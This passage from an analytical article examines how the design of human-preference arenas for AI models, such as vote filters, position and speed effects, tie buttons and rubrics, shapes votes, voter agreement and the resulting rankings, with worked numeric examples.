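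Voters can also pass test questions by guessing. Someone who picks at random passes a two-option question half the time and two such questions a quarter of the time. Five questions reduce the chance to about 3%, but visitors to Chatbot Arena averaged fewer than three conversations each, too few for five tests. Visitors also come to see results for their own requests, and many would leave if the site kept showing them somebody else's. Test questions therefore suit paid panels better than open arenas, though paid annotators can still share the answers, a weakness acknowledged in the golden-questions paper.

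De Langis and colleagues suggest asking about the later part of each answer, which readers tend to skip. Such questions could encourage voters to finish reading and identify those who don't. For a game, a question about level two would serve the same purpose, provided that the game has a second level and an ordinary player can reach it.

### Ways of making people look

An arena can require some inspection before it accepts a vote, or collect every vote and discard the doubtful ones later.

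*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) had 194 designers, developers, researchers and other professionals compare websites and apps from ten AI design tools. They had to view each site full screen before voting, so nobody could vote after seeing only the top of a page in a narrow panel. They then chose the project they would be more likely to deliver to a client.

The full-screen rule ensures that an expert has viewed both sites in full screen, but not that they tried using either one. Ten of the study's 30 briefs asked for web apps with saved data and at least two screens. An expert could satisfy the rule without saving anything or opening a second screen. This matters less for UI-Bench than it would for Code Arena, because UI-Bench is meant to measure visual design.

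To limit fatigue, Jung and colleagues split the voting into sessions of 30 votes and recommended a day's break between them. They asked each expert for 60 votes but didn't require them. The study collected 4,075 votes, an average of 21 per expert, so many experts can't have finished even one session, and fatigue was probably a smaller risk than the researchers had planned for.

UI-Bench also offered no tie option. This stops experts from using ties to avoid difficult decisions, but it doesn't make them inspect the sites more closely. An expert who hasn't inspected the sites, or who sees no difference between them, still has to pick one. In a ranking that counts a tie as half a win, a random choice has the same average effect as a tie but adds more noise.

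Chi and colleagues instead used a filter that kept only votes that took between 60 seconds and ten minutes. The lower limit removes most votes cast after a quick glance. The upper limit removes votes from people who left the tab open and came back later, but also from anyone who spent 15 minutes testing two complicated apps. A vote can fall within both limits even if the voter never used both sites.

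BigCodeArena's filter required at least two turns and some code that had run. A second turn is useful evidence of inspection, since a user who asks for brighter colours has probably seen the first version. Execution is weaker evidence because the site waits for both programs to run before it displays either, so code can run without the voter looking closely at the result. The filter may also favour requests whose first output needs repair, since a user who gets a perfect game on the first attempt has less reason to continue.

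Filtering votes afterward takes less work than requiring voters to inspect both outputs, and it doesn't annoy visitors. It also lets researchers change the threshold later and see how that affects the ranking. A requirement can improve a vote before the voter casts it, but people may comply mechanically, opening each site full screen and closing it. To find out whether either method works, an arena would have to assign it to voters at random and compare their votes on the same outputs.

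### How a minimum time can reverse a ranking

A time filter that discards quick votes as careless will probably also discard many that reflect a clear preference. In the drift-diffusion model, which is well supported in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this model to argue that stronger preferences lead to faster responses.

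Let μ be the difference in appeal between A and B, and let a be the amount of evidence the person requires. With the noise set to a standard level, the model gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aμ))

average decision time = (a / μ) × tanh(aμ)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero. The first formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the drift-diffusion model reduces to Bradley-Terry when response time is ignored. The second formula shows what happens to the time. If the person would choose A 90% of the time, the average decision takes 73% as long as it would for an evenly matched pair. At 99%, it takes only 43% as long.

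The time an arena records includes the time a person needs to take in the options, which *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) separates from the decision time. For a pair of games, loading and playing probably take up most of the total, so the formula won't predict the total accurately. But an obvious failure, such as a frog that doesn't move, shortens the playing time as well as the decision time.

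Suppose an arena collects 1,000 decisive votes between models A and B. In 200 battles, B's frog doesn't respond to any key. The voters try both games, notice the fault and choose A within 20 seconds. In the other 800, both games work. Voters play for two minutes and choose B 55% of the time, because its games look better. The arena then discards every vote that took less than 60 seconds.

| Votes counted | Wins for A | Wins for B | Result |
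|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 560 | 440 | A leads by 42 rating points |
| Votes of at least 60 seconds | 360 | 440 | B leads by 35 |

The filter has removed all 200 of B's broken games and reversed the ranking, even though every discarded vote came from someone who had tried both games.

Real data would also include careless votes. If another 100 people voted at random within a few seconds, A's lead without the filter would fall from 42 points to about 38. If all 100 chose B for its prettier title screen, A would still lead by about 6 points. B would need more than 120 such votes to take the lead. In this example, the filter does more damage than 100 careless voters would.

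The filter could help if broken games were rare and many people voted on title screens alone. An arena can check this by calculating the ranking with and without the filter and replaying a sample of the discarded battles. If most of them contain an obvious failure, the quick votes were probably sound.

Filtering votes can also leave gaps in training data. Chi and colleagues removed failed builds from their data, so their reward models had no examples of these failures to learn from, and training needed separate penalties for them. A minimum time could create a similar gap by discarding quick votes against sites that load normally but break at the first click. An automatic build check wouldn't catch those sites.

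The arena could accept any vote, however quick, if the voter had clicked or pressed a key in both games, which would keep the 200 valid votes in the example. A vote for A after 20 seconds because B's frog wouldn't move would count, but a vote from someone who spent five minutes on A and never tried B would not. Blank pages would need an exception because they have nothing to click.

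## Which features of the voting page change the vote?

A voter who tries both frog games can still be influenced by the page. One game may appear on the left or finish loading first, or the page may have no tie button. Researchers have measured a few of these effects in human votes, but the evidence is thin, and some seemingly relevant results come from LLM judges, which have their own biases.

### Position

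The largest order effect in a published arena comes from code completion. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the code editor VS Code that suggests the next lines as a programmer types. It shows suggestions from two models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and either counts as a vote. A programmer who wants neither keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

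Users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. The extension put the models in random order, so the top suggestions were no better on average.

The researchers checked whether people were pressing Tab by reflex because it is the easier keystroke. The median user took six seconds to accept a top suggestion and nine to accept a bottom one, so they concluded that it wasn't a reflex. But a programmer can spend six seconds reading only the top suggestion, decide it is good enough and press Tab. Consistent with this, when the two suggestions were very similar, people who chose the bottom one took longer than usual, presumably because they were comparing the two, while people who chose the top one didn't.

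Random order stops this habit from favouring any one model in the long run, since each model is on top about half the time, but the votes are still less informative than unbiased ones. Suppose people with no position bias would choose model A over model B 60% of the time. The table compares this case with two simple kinds of bias, either of which would give the top position 86% of the votes if the models were equally good.

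| How people vote | A wins when on top | A wins when below | A wins overall | Apparent lead | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70 points | 263 |
| The top position is worth 315 extra points | 90% | 20% | 54.9% | 34 points | about 1,100 |
| 72% of voters take the top one without comparing | 89% | 17% | 52.8% | 19 points | about 3,400 |

A stays ahead in every case, so the ranking order doesn't change, but the lead shrinks and takes far more votes to detect. Individual labels are affected more than the ranking, because A loses at least 80% of the time when it is shown below, even though most people prefer it. A reward model trained on those labels has to average out a lot of noise.

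An arena that records positions can add a position term to the Bradley-Terry fit, as Arena did in May 2026 for battles that began as ordinary chats. If the top position adds a fixed number of points, this correction restores the full 70-point lead and cuts the votes needed from about 1,100 to about 530. If most voters never read the bottom suggestion, it recovers only about 41 points of that lead, because those voters' choices contain no information about which suggestion was better.

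Copilot Arena logged the position of each output, but its published fit doesn't adjust for position. This omission probably explains part of why its best and worst models are only about 38 points apart.

The 86% figure is a poor guide to arenas for websites, because these usually have two equal panels and two equal buttons, and because programmers are used to pressing Tab to accept a single suggestion. Arena says its votes from ordinary chats favoured the model on the left, but hasn't said by how much.

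Designers can also reduce the bias before anyone votes by making both choices equally easy to see and select. In Copilot Arena's pilot tests, the top suggestion continued a line the programmer had already started, while the bottom one was entirely grey preview text. This confused people, so the team repeated the first line to make the two look alike, but the keystrokes for selecting them remained unequal.

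Position bias cannot be measured from answer labels that were assigned at random after people voted. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time in 27,734 comparisons, some of them from LMArena, but the researchers had assigned the labels A and B in this way. The result would be close to 50% even if every voter had clicked on the left.

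#### LLM judges

The relabelling came before the LLM judges chose, so Wedgwood and colleagues' results for them are informative. GPT-5.1 chose the second answer 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) instead favoured the first answer on average. When shown each pair in both orders, they chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Their verdict stayed the same after a swap 64.8% of the time.

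Since even the direction varies between LLM judges, these results don't predict what people will do. A researcher can correct for order by asking a model to judge a pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and keeping only the verdicts that agree. A person would remember the first round, so an arena would have to show the reversed pair to somebody else.

### Speed

A voting page can show each output as soon as it is ready or hold back the faster one until both are done. BigCodeArena waits until both models have finished writing and both programs have run, because Zhuo and colleagues were concerned that people might otherwise prefer the faster answer even when it was worse. Copilot Arena also waits. Code Arena displays apps while the models build them, so a voter may start playing one frog game while the other is still unfinished.

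*Worth the Wait?* (2026) explains that people may treat the time an answer takes as a sign of its quality, but that accounts differ on whether faster answers seem better or worse. The designers of compar:IA, a French public arena, expect faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable.

Experiments outside arenas point both ways:

- In *QoNext* (2025), ratings fell sharply when text appeared at a tenth of a second per token. At that speed, the average Chatbot Arena answer would take 27 seconds to appear, compared with under three at the fastest speed tested.
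- *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested spoken-style conversation with virtual characters. Of 54 participants, 31 favoured the characters that replied in 1.5 seconds, the shortest delay, and longer delays made the characters seem less competent.
- *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that answers seemed more thoughtful after 9 to 20 seconds than after two. The effect was small, and the delay made no significant difference to how clear or relevant the answers seemed.

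The results may disagree because the tasks differed. A pause is awkward in conversation but may suggest careful work when someone has asked for advice or a piece of writing. None of these results comes from side-by-side votes, so an arena can't use them to correct its ratings.

When Chi, Chen and colleagues added response time to their Bradley-Terry fit for Copilot Arena, slower models did slightly worse (coefficient −0.17, 95% interval −0.33 to 0.00). However, both suggestions appeared at the same time, so users could not see which model had been slower. The coefficient may reflect something else that slow models have in common, or chance. Adjusting for response time and length together left the broad tiers of the ranking unchanged.

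Speed had a clearer effect on whether people voted at all. Users had to wait for the slower of the two models, and the longer they waited, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion. The team therefore made the extension favour pairs in which both models were fast, which reduced the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. The selection remained partly random so that slower models still appeared, and each model received at least 2,000 votes. Even so, the votes on slow pairs may come from unusually patient programmers.

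#### When speed is part of the product

Showing both outputs at the same time hides differences in speed, which real users may care about. Suppose model A builds a frog game in 20 seconds and model B takes four minutes. A voter who sees both games after four minutes may choose B for its slightly smoother controls. Someone planning ten rounds of changes would wait 40 minutes for B but less than four for A, and might well prefer A.

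This matters even more for code completion, because a suggestion is useless once the programmer has typed the line. Chi, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their extension was slower than commercial tools such as GitHub Copilot.

An arena could show both outputs at the same time and publish each model's typical response time beside its rating, so developers can decide how much speed matters to them. To measure how much speed affects votes, the arena could show outputs as they finish in a random half of battles and compare the two sets of ratings. It could also delay some outputs at random, which would separate the effect of waiting from other differences between fast and slow models. Code Arena stores the response time with each vote, but without random delays, those records can't isolate the effect of waiting any more than Copilot Arena's coefficient can.

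### Tie buttons and forced choices

If a voting page has no "tie" or "both bad" button, the arena's operators have to guess why somebody didn't vote. Copilot Arena served over 4.5 million suggestions, about 390 for every vote. When a programmer didn't vote, both suggestions may have been wrong, or the programmer may have ignored them or already typed the line.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* questions whether ties should affect ratings. Leaving ratings unchanged after a tie improved predictions of battle results by 1–3% across several rating systems. The gain is small, but it fits the paper's finding that ties are more common on easy requests.

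The choice of buttons can change the result even when everyone's opinions stay the same. Suppose again that 600 voters prefer A, 400 prefer B and 500 can't decide.

| What the undecided voters do | Points for A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Press "tie", which counts as half a win each | 850 and 650 | A leads by 47 rating points |
| Skip the vote | 600 and 400 | A leads by 70 |
| Have to choose, and pick at random | About 850 and 650 | A leads by about 47, with more noise |
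| Have to choose, and 80% pick B's prettier title screen | 700 and 800 | B leads by 23 |

Forcing voters to choose can reveal faint preferences that they would otherwise report as ties. But when two outputs work equally well, voters may choose based on whatever they notice first. An arena can keep the tie button, ask voters who press it which output they lean toward, and store the two answers separately.

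Arena now combines votes from different voting forms. Regular battles allow ties, but in battles that begin as ordinary chats, Arena drops skipped votes, so every remaining vote is for one model. As the example shows, the lack of ties alone can widen the gap between two models. The corrections Arena announced for these battles don't account for this.

More detailed forms can show why someone voted as they did. BigCodeArena let voters add optional judgements on correctness, efficiency, explanation, maintainability and interface design. A voter could say, for example, that game A is better written but game B looks nicer. However, the people who answer optional questions may not be typical.

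### What the page asks

Arena's help page tells people to vote for the response they prefer, while *How It Works* asks which answer best fits their needs. UI-Bench asked which project people would be more likely to deliver to a client. A voter may answer these questions differently. For example, someone might prefer a frog game with silly sound effects but deliver a plainer one to a client.

No published experiment seems to have varied the question voters are asked in an arena while keeping the outputs the same. The closest evidence is a survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), in which 15 people rated how harmful prompts were from 1 to 100. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the average score by 17.7 points across two pairs of prompts, though the shift was statistically significant in only one pair. The survey reworded the prompts being rated, not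 the question people were answering, so it shows at most that judgements can be sensitive to wording.

Copilot Arena avoids the problem of wording by counting a programmer's acceptance of a code suggestion as the vote. Accepting a suggestion puts it into the programmer's own file, so the vote is closer to "which would you use?" than to "which do you like?". Copilot Arena's ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The differences between the two arenas' rankings can't be attributed to the form of the vote, because the users and tasks also differed and the comparison covered at most ten models.

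An arena could easily find out whether the wording changes votes by randomly assigning the two questions to people judging the same outputs. Until someone does, developers should choose the wording that matches the decision they have to make. For example, a design agency could ask about clients, and a company training a model for casual games could ask which game people would keep playing.

### Sample prompts

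Many arenas offer sample prompts so that new visitors can start a battle with one click instead of writing their own prompt. This brings in more votes but gives a few prompts an outsized influence on the ranking. Visitors who use these prompts may also have less reason to care about the result, since they didn't need the answer.

Arena found that a large share of WebDev Arena's votes came from the samples on its main screen. Removing duplicates cut the data by 40%, from 103,096 votes to 61,473. This caused only a few minor swaps in the ranking, involving models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

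This suggests that the samples weren't distorting the overall order much. A popular sample that asks for a chess game could still have a large effect on a separate ranking for games while hardly moving the overall one. A new model could also be unusually good or bad at one of the samples. Arena would have to repeat the comparison for each category and each new set of samples to rule out these effects.

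Removing all duplicates also widens confidence intervals by about 30%, because it leaves 40% fewer votes. Arena's later rule for its other rankings, in use since July 2025, removed only about 10% of votes. It counts how often each prompt appears, treats the most frequent 0.5% as overused, and keeps only a limited number of votes on each of those. In January 2026 the company extended the removal of duplicates to image and video generation. The method compares a short code computed from each prompt, so it normally catches exact copies but would miss rewordings such as "make a frog game" and "build a frog game".

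Arena used to publish separate image rankings for prompts that visitors wrote and prompts that the site supplied. It retired those categories in February 2026. Keeping them would have been useful, because a gap between the two rankings is an early sign that the supplied prompts affect the results.

Repeated prompts also let an arena's operators measure how often visitors agree, which they can't do with requests that appear only once. They could store one pair of frog games, for example, and show it to many visitors. They would need to keep those votes out of the main ranking or give them little weight.

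### Changing the page

A redesign can change several of these features at once. For example, replacing two narrow panels with one full-width view changes which layout people see, which output they see first and how much effort it takes to compare the outputs. The ratings may then shift even though no model has changed.

When Arena launched Code Arena in November 2025, it acknowledged that any change to the interface can affect how people vote. It said it audits each change for bias before adopting it, measures the effect on votes, and corrects for that effect before updating the leaderboard.

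Arena doesn't seem to have published any of these audits. None of the research posts it listed from November 2025 to mid-November 2026 is devoted to one, and its product changelog for May to October 2026 describes new features but not their effect on votes. The May 2026 note about battles from ordinary chats comes closest in that period, but it gives no figures for the size of the biases it corrects or for the ratings before and after, so outsiders can't tell whether the correction was adequate.

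An earlier LMArena post, *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, compares votes from before and after a new interface launched on 27 May 2025. The new page let people continue a conversation after voting and gave the next two models the winning answer from the previous round as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model instead received the previous answer from its own side.

About 70% of votes were the first in their conversation. When LMArena included later votes, every Gemini model's score fell, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell much less when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. Continuing from the winning answer was meant to make conversations smoother, but it apparently gave models an advantage when that answer was like their own.

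The comparison wasn't randomised, so people who keep voting may differ from those who stop after one round, and their later requests may be harder. The mix of prompts also changed over the same period, partly because LMArena had switched to a stricter method of classifying them. The post still shows what an audit could look for, and LMArena released 140,000 conversations from the period so others could check.

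Changes can also affect who votes. Arena's video battles began on the chat service Discord, where people could vote on videos that others had requested. After the company moved the battles to its website, only the person who wrote the prompt could vote. While both groups were voting, Arena published a separate ranking based on prompt writers' votes, which made it possible to compare the groups. It ended that ranking in March 2026 because all new votes came from prompt writers.

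A proper audit would randomly assign visitors to the old or new page during the same weeks, with the same mix of models. The arena could then compare how often each group chose the response on the left, declared a tie or quit without voting. Those differences are fairly easy to detect because the arena can pool all its battles.

Effects on particular models are harder to find. Detecting a change in one pair's win rate from 55% to 50% takes about 2,100 decisive votes on each version of the page. Even Code Arena's total in June 2026 averaged fewer than 100 votes per possible pair of models. An audit would have to compare each model's rating between the two pages, or collect extra votes on a few pairs chosen in advance, such as a plain but reliable model against one known for attractive designs.

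## How far do voters agree, with each other and over time?

Most battles in an arena get only one vote. If a second voter would often have picked the other output, the vote depends as much on who cast it as on the outputs. Researchers check this by having several people judge the same battles and counting how often their votes match.

### How to measure agreement

The agreement rate is the share of battles on which two judges give the same label. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, define it as a probability: pick a question at random, pick two different judges at random, and ask how likely they are to agree. The answer depends heavily on ties. Suppose two people judge the same 100 pairs of games:

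| | Second person: A | Second person: tie | Second person: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: A | 27 | 8 | 3 |
| First person: tie | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| First person: B | 3 | 7 | 27 |

The two voters give the same label in 64 of the 100 battles, an agreement rate of 64%. Both name a winner in 60 battles, and they pick the same one in 54 of those, or 90%. They pick opposite winners in the other six. In the remaining 30 disagreements, one voter picks a winner and the other calls a tie.

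People differ in how readily they declare a tie, so the 64% partly reflects that difference. The 90% makes agreement look higher than it is, because it leaves out the 40 battles that at least one person couldn't decide.

Agreement can be harder to interpret when voters are allowed to call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared AI-generated research ideas, human judges gave the same label only 44.0% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time. People choosing among the three labels at random would contradict each other in just 22% of comparisons, so the 10% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Other studies remove the tie option. *DesignPref* (2025) had 20 professional designers compare generated screens on a four-point scale with no neutral choice, so they had to favor one screen but could say how strongly.

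Some agreement is luck. Two people tossing coins agree half the time, and with three equally common labels they agree a third of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the table, the two people's voting habits would produce 34% agreement by chance, so kappa is 0.45. Without the ties, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80, so correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect of ties.

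Correcting for chance matters most when the raw agreement rate looks respectable. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people choosing between two generated screens agreed 62.4% of the time, but kappa was 0.248, only about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement.

Agreement also depends on how closely matched the models are, so a study can report high agreement just by pairing strong models with weak ones. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's decisive verdicts matched people's about 70% of the time for closely matched models and nearly 100% of the time when one model was much stronger.

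### Early figures from chat

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Two people judging the first answers agreed 63% of the time when ties were included and 81% when they were excluded. For answers to a follow-up question, the figures were 67% and 82%.

In the Chatbot Arena paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues compared ordinary visitors' votes with expert judgments. The experts were graduate students who rejudged 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, without seeing the models' names. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Visitors agreed with the experts 72.8% to 83.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of the battles against one weaker model and 79.4% of those against the other.

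The researchers concluded that the visitors' votes were of decent quality. They attributed most disagreements among the experts to requests with no right answer. Visitors disagreed with the experts somewhat more often than the experts disagreed with each other, which the researchers attributed mostly to visitors making mistakes and missing factual errors.

But the experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 82.5% to 89.4% of these battles, so a visitor who always chose it without reading would usually have matched them. If the published win rates are shares of decisive votes, chance alone would produce 67% to 75% agreement between visitors and experts, and kappa falls between about zero and 0.4. Each disagreement lowers kappa more when one label dominates, but even so, the raw agreement rates are weaker evidence of careful voting than they appear.

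### Experts vote again on WebDev Arena

The most useful figures for generated websites come from *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which started with 10,501 public battles that visitors to WebDev Arena had already judged. The researchers filtered out duplicates, unclear requests, requests that needed little interaction, and apps that didn't run. Two experts judged 100 battles again by using the running apps. The researchers then tried judging with a rubric, a written list of things to check.

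| Who judged | Battles | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no rubric | 100 | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts and the original voters | 100 | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two experts, rubric written by people | 50 | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Same battles, rubric written by an LLM | 50 | 90.0% | 95.1% |

Without a rubric, the experts picked opposite winners in at most six of the 100 battles, if the 91.3% agreement rate covers only battles in which both named a winner. That would mean one expert named a winner and the other didn't in at least 29 of their 35 disagreements.

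They differed more from the original voters. When both sides named a winner, the experts picked the other app nearly a quarter of the time. Some of those votes were probably careless, but there are other explanations:

- The original voters had written the requests and knew what they wanted.
- They used the apps in WebDev Arena's own preview, while the experts used copies that the researchers had deployed separately.
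- They could vote "both bad", which the experts' three labels didn't include. Li and colleagues point out that this label can hide a battle in which one flawed app was clearly better.
- The experts were two of the paper's authors. Two computer scientists working on the same project may share priorities that a visitor doesn't.

The 53.0% therefore can't be read as the share of votes that were right.

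### Does a rubric make the labels truer?

Each rubric was a tree of yes-or-no checks covering what the user wanted, what the page contained and how it behaved. For a frog game, the checks might include whether cars move along the road and whether the score rises when the frog gets across. Li and colleagues estimate that writing a rubric by hand takes about 20 minutes. The LLM's rubrics averaged about 30 checks and worked nearly as well, so the researchers used them to label the final set of 654 battles. On a sample of these, the two annotators agreed 89.7% of the time.

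A rubric can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Judges instructed to pick whichever page had more blue would agree almost perfectly. A sensible rubric probably does help judges notice faults, because they have to play a game to check whether its score rises. But it also determines what they count, replacing their priorities with those of whoever wrote it. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

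The guidelines that came with the rubrics included choices of this kind. Annotators had to put working functions ahead of looks unless the request was mainly about design, and to name a winner instead of a tie whenever they saw an important difference. The second rule could explain much of the improvement by itself, because agreement rose by 27 points when ties counted but by only about four when they didn't, which is about two battles out of 50.

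Li and colleagues report agreement of over 80%, compared with 63% for MT-Bench, and take the difference as confirmation that their labels are reliable. But MT-Bench's annotators had no rubric like theirs, so the closer comparison is between the 65.0% agreement they found without the rubric and MT-Bench's 63%.

One result suggests that the labels aren't simply a product of the rubrics. LLM judges comparing two apps matched the final labels about as often when they gave a direct preference as when they followed the rubric. If the labels only reflected the rubrics, following the rubric should have helped. But the judges may have applied the rubric badly, and there is some evidence that they did. In one case, the LLM judge marked a feature as missing when the page had a row for rating a "Presentation" and the rubric expected "Demonstration".

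Testing whether the labels are correct requires a standard that doesn't depend on the same judges, such as whether people can complete a set of tasks on each site. But if an arena is meant to measure what its visitors like, a label made with someone else's rubric may be less accurate than the original vote.

### What happens when reviewers correct the votes

Reviewers can also correct bad votes. For *WebCraftBench* (September 2026), Liu, Zou and colleagues took 200 sessions from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena, 197 of which had two valid apps. To remove what they call irresponsible votes, they had six annotators review and correct every vote. Two more people then checked a random 20%.

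The paper doesn't report how many votes the annotators changed, which would have been a useful estimate of how many ordinary votes look wrong after careful inspection. It also doesn't report how often the last two reviewers disagreed with the first six.

Liu and colleagues used the corrected votes to test an automatic scoring system in which an AI agent explores each app. The system's choice matched the corrected vote in 168 of the 197 pairs, or 85.3%. Without the agreement rate for the uncorrected votes, we can't tell how much the corrections contributed to this result. If the reviewers cared more about working functions than the original voters did, their corrections would have made the votes more likely to match a system that tests functions.

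Agreement again depended on how close the pair was, at 73.8% for the 65 pairs with the most similar automatic scores and 98.0% for the 50 pairs with the largest differences. The one exception among those 50 was a vote for a polished Sudoku game that crashed when play began, over a plainer game that worked. That label remained after the review, perhaps because the reviewers missed the crash or decided that the voter was entitled to prefer the better-looking game. Anyone who corrects votes has to decide whether to accept such preferences, and reviewers may disagree.

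### What careless votes do to a ranking

A ranking can survive a lot of carelessness, provided it is random. Suppose people who inspect both games choose model A over model B 70% of the time, which is a lead of 147 rating points. If 30% of all votes are random, half of those go to A, so its win rate becomes

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%

and its lead shrinks to 100 points. The last column uses Lee's formula for the number of votes needed to detect a difference.

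| Share of random votes | A's win rate | Apparent lead | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 147 points | 66 |
| 10% | 68% | 131 points | 81 |
| 30% | 64% | 100 points | 134 |
| 50% | 60% | 70 points | 263 |

A stays ahead in every row. Random votes pull a win rate towards 50% but never past it, so with enough votes the ranking is still correct, as long as random votes are about equally common across pairs of models. They do make close models harder to tell apart. With 30% random votes, an arena needs about twice as many votes for the same comparison.

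A bias that many voters share can change the ranking. Suppose 30% of all votes go to B because of its prettier title screen, and the rest come from careful voters, who prefer A 60% of the time. A's win rate falls to 42%, and B leads by 56 Elo points. If those 30% had voted at random instead, A would still lead by 49 Elo points. Collecting more votes won't correct this bias, and a reward model trained on them will learn it.

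Agreement rates don't reveal a shared bias and may even hide it. If careful voters comparing two games split 60 to 40 in favour of A, two of them agree 52% of the time. If 60% of all voters instead choose B for its title screen and the rest still split 60 to 40, A's share drops to 24%, and agreement between two voters rises to 64% because more people are ignoring the game itself.

In the relabelled Chatbot Arena battles, GPT-4-Turbo won less often with visitors than with the two experts, as it would if some visitors voted at random. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of visitors' votes and 89.4% and 86.9% of the experts'. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, it won 76.3% of visitors' votes and 82.5% and 89.4% of the experts'. If the experts were right, random votes making up 15% to 33% of the total could explain the gaps, depending on the expert and the opponent. But visitors who liked something about the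 weaker models' answers would produce the same gaps, so the gaps don't measure carelessness.

### Separating error from taste

Two people may vote differently on the same pair of frog games because one of them missed a fault, they tried different things, or both were nearly indifferent. They may also want different kinds of games. If half the visitors like hard games and half like easy ones, an even split is the correct result, and more careful voting won't change it.

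How much voters agree depends on what they are judging. In the study of generated interfaces, agreement was about 72% for forms but only 54% to 57% for terms-of-service pages, camera screens, media players and login pages. The researchers suggest that people agree more about screens with a structured layout and a clear main action.

Ratings don't show how much voters disagree. If model A has a 70% win rate, voters could have agreed about every battle, with A winning 70% of them. Opinion could also have split 70 to 30 on every battle, so that two voters would agree only 58% of the time. Both cases produce the same rating, and an arena's operators can distinguish them only by showing the same battle to several people.

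Showing one person the same battle twice measures how consistent that person's choice is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chat answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The researchers still tested their models only on the strong preferences.

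If a voter departs from their usual choice one time in five, two of their votes on the same battle will agree 68% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two equally inconsistent people with identical tastes would also agree 68% of the time. If two such visitors agree 60% of the time, inconsistency accounts for 32 of the 40 points of disagreement, and differences in taste add the other eight. This calculation ignores ties and treats every battle as equally difficult, but it shows why an arena needs repeated votes from the same people to tell how much disagreement comes from taste.

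When a pair is repeated, people may repeat a vote they remember. To reduce this, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) left a long gap before repeating a pair and reversed the order of the answers. It also included pairs of identical answers as a check. Its annotators rated how similar two answers were, which is probably easier than choosing the better one. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale, and 46 of the 48 judgements on identical answers gave the top score for similarity. An arena could run a similar check by occasionally showing the same frog game on both sides. Visitors should call it a tie, and if those who pick a winner tend to choose the left one, that is position bias.

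A voter can be consistent without being well informed. Someone who never gets past a game's title screen, for example, may make the same choice every time. To find out whether that choice is a mistake or a preference, an arena's operators have to show the voter what they missed and ask them to vote again.

Zheng and colleagues did something similar for MT-Bench. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, they showed the person GPT-4's judgement. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably overlooked something, while others may have given in to a confident explanation. Showing voters a plain fact, such as "nobody can cross the river in game A", would be a better test for oversights than showing them an argument for game B. Voters who still prefer A after learning this fact haven't made a mistake, but have a different taste from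 most players.

### Do voters' standards change?

Even if voters agree with each other now, their judgments of the same outputs may change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only battles between models that didn't change, which were either dated, fixed versions published by a company or models that anyone could download.

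For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The choice between the two models was steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes didn't change (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). It had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, but the data from those months are sparse and cover few models.

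Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Each voter has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept, and presses "both bad" when even the better answer falls below it:

both bad if max(quality of A, quality of B) < r

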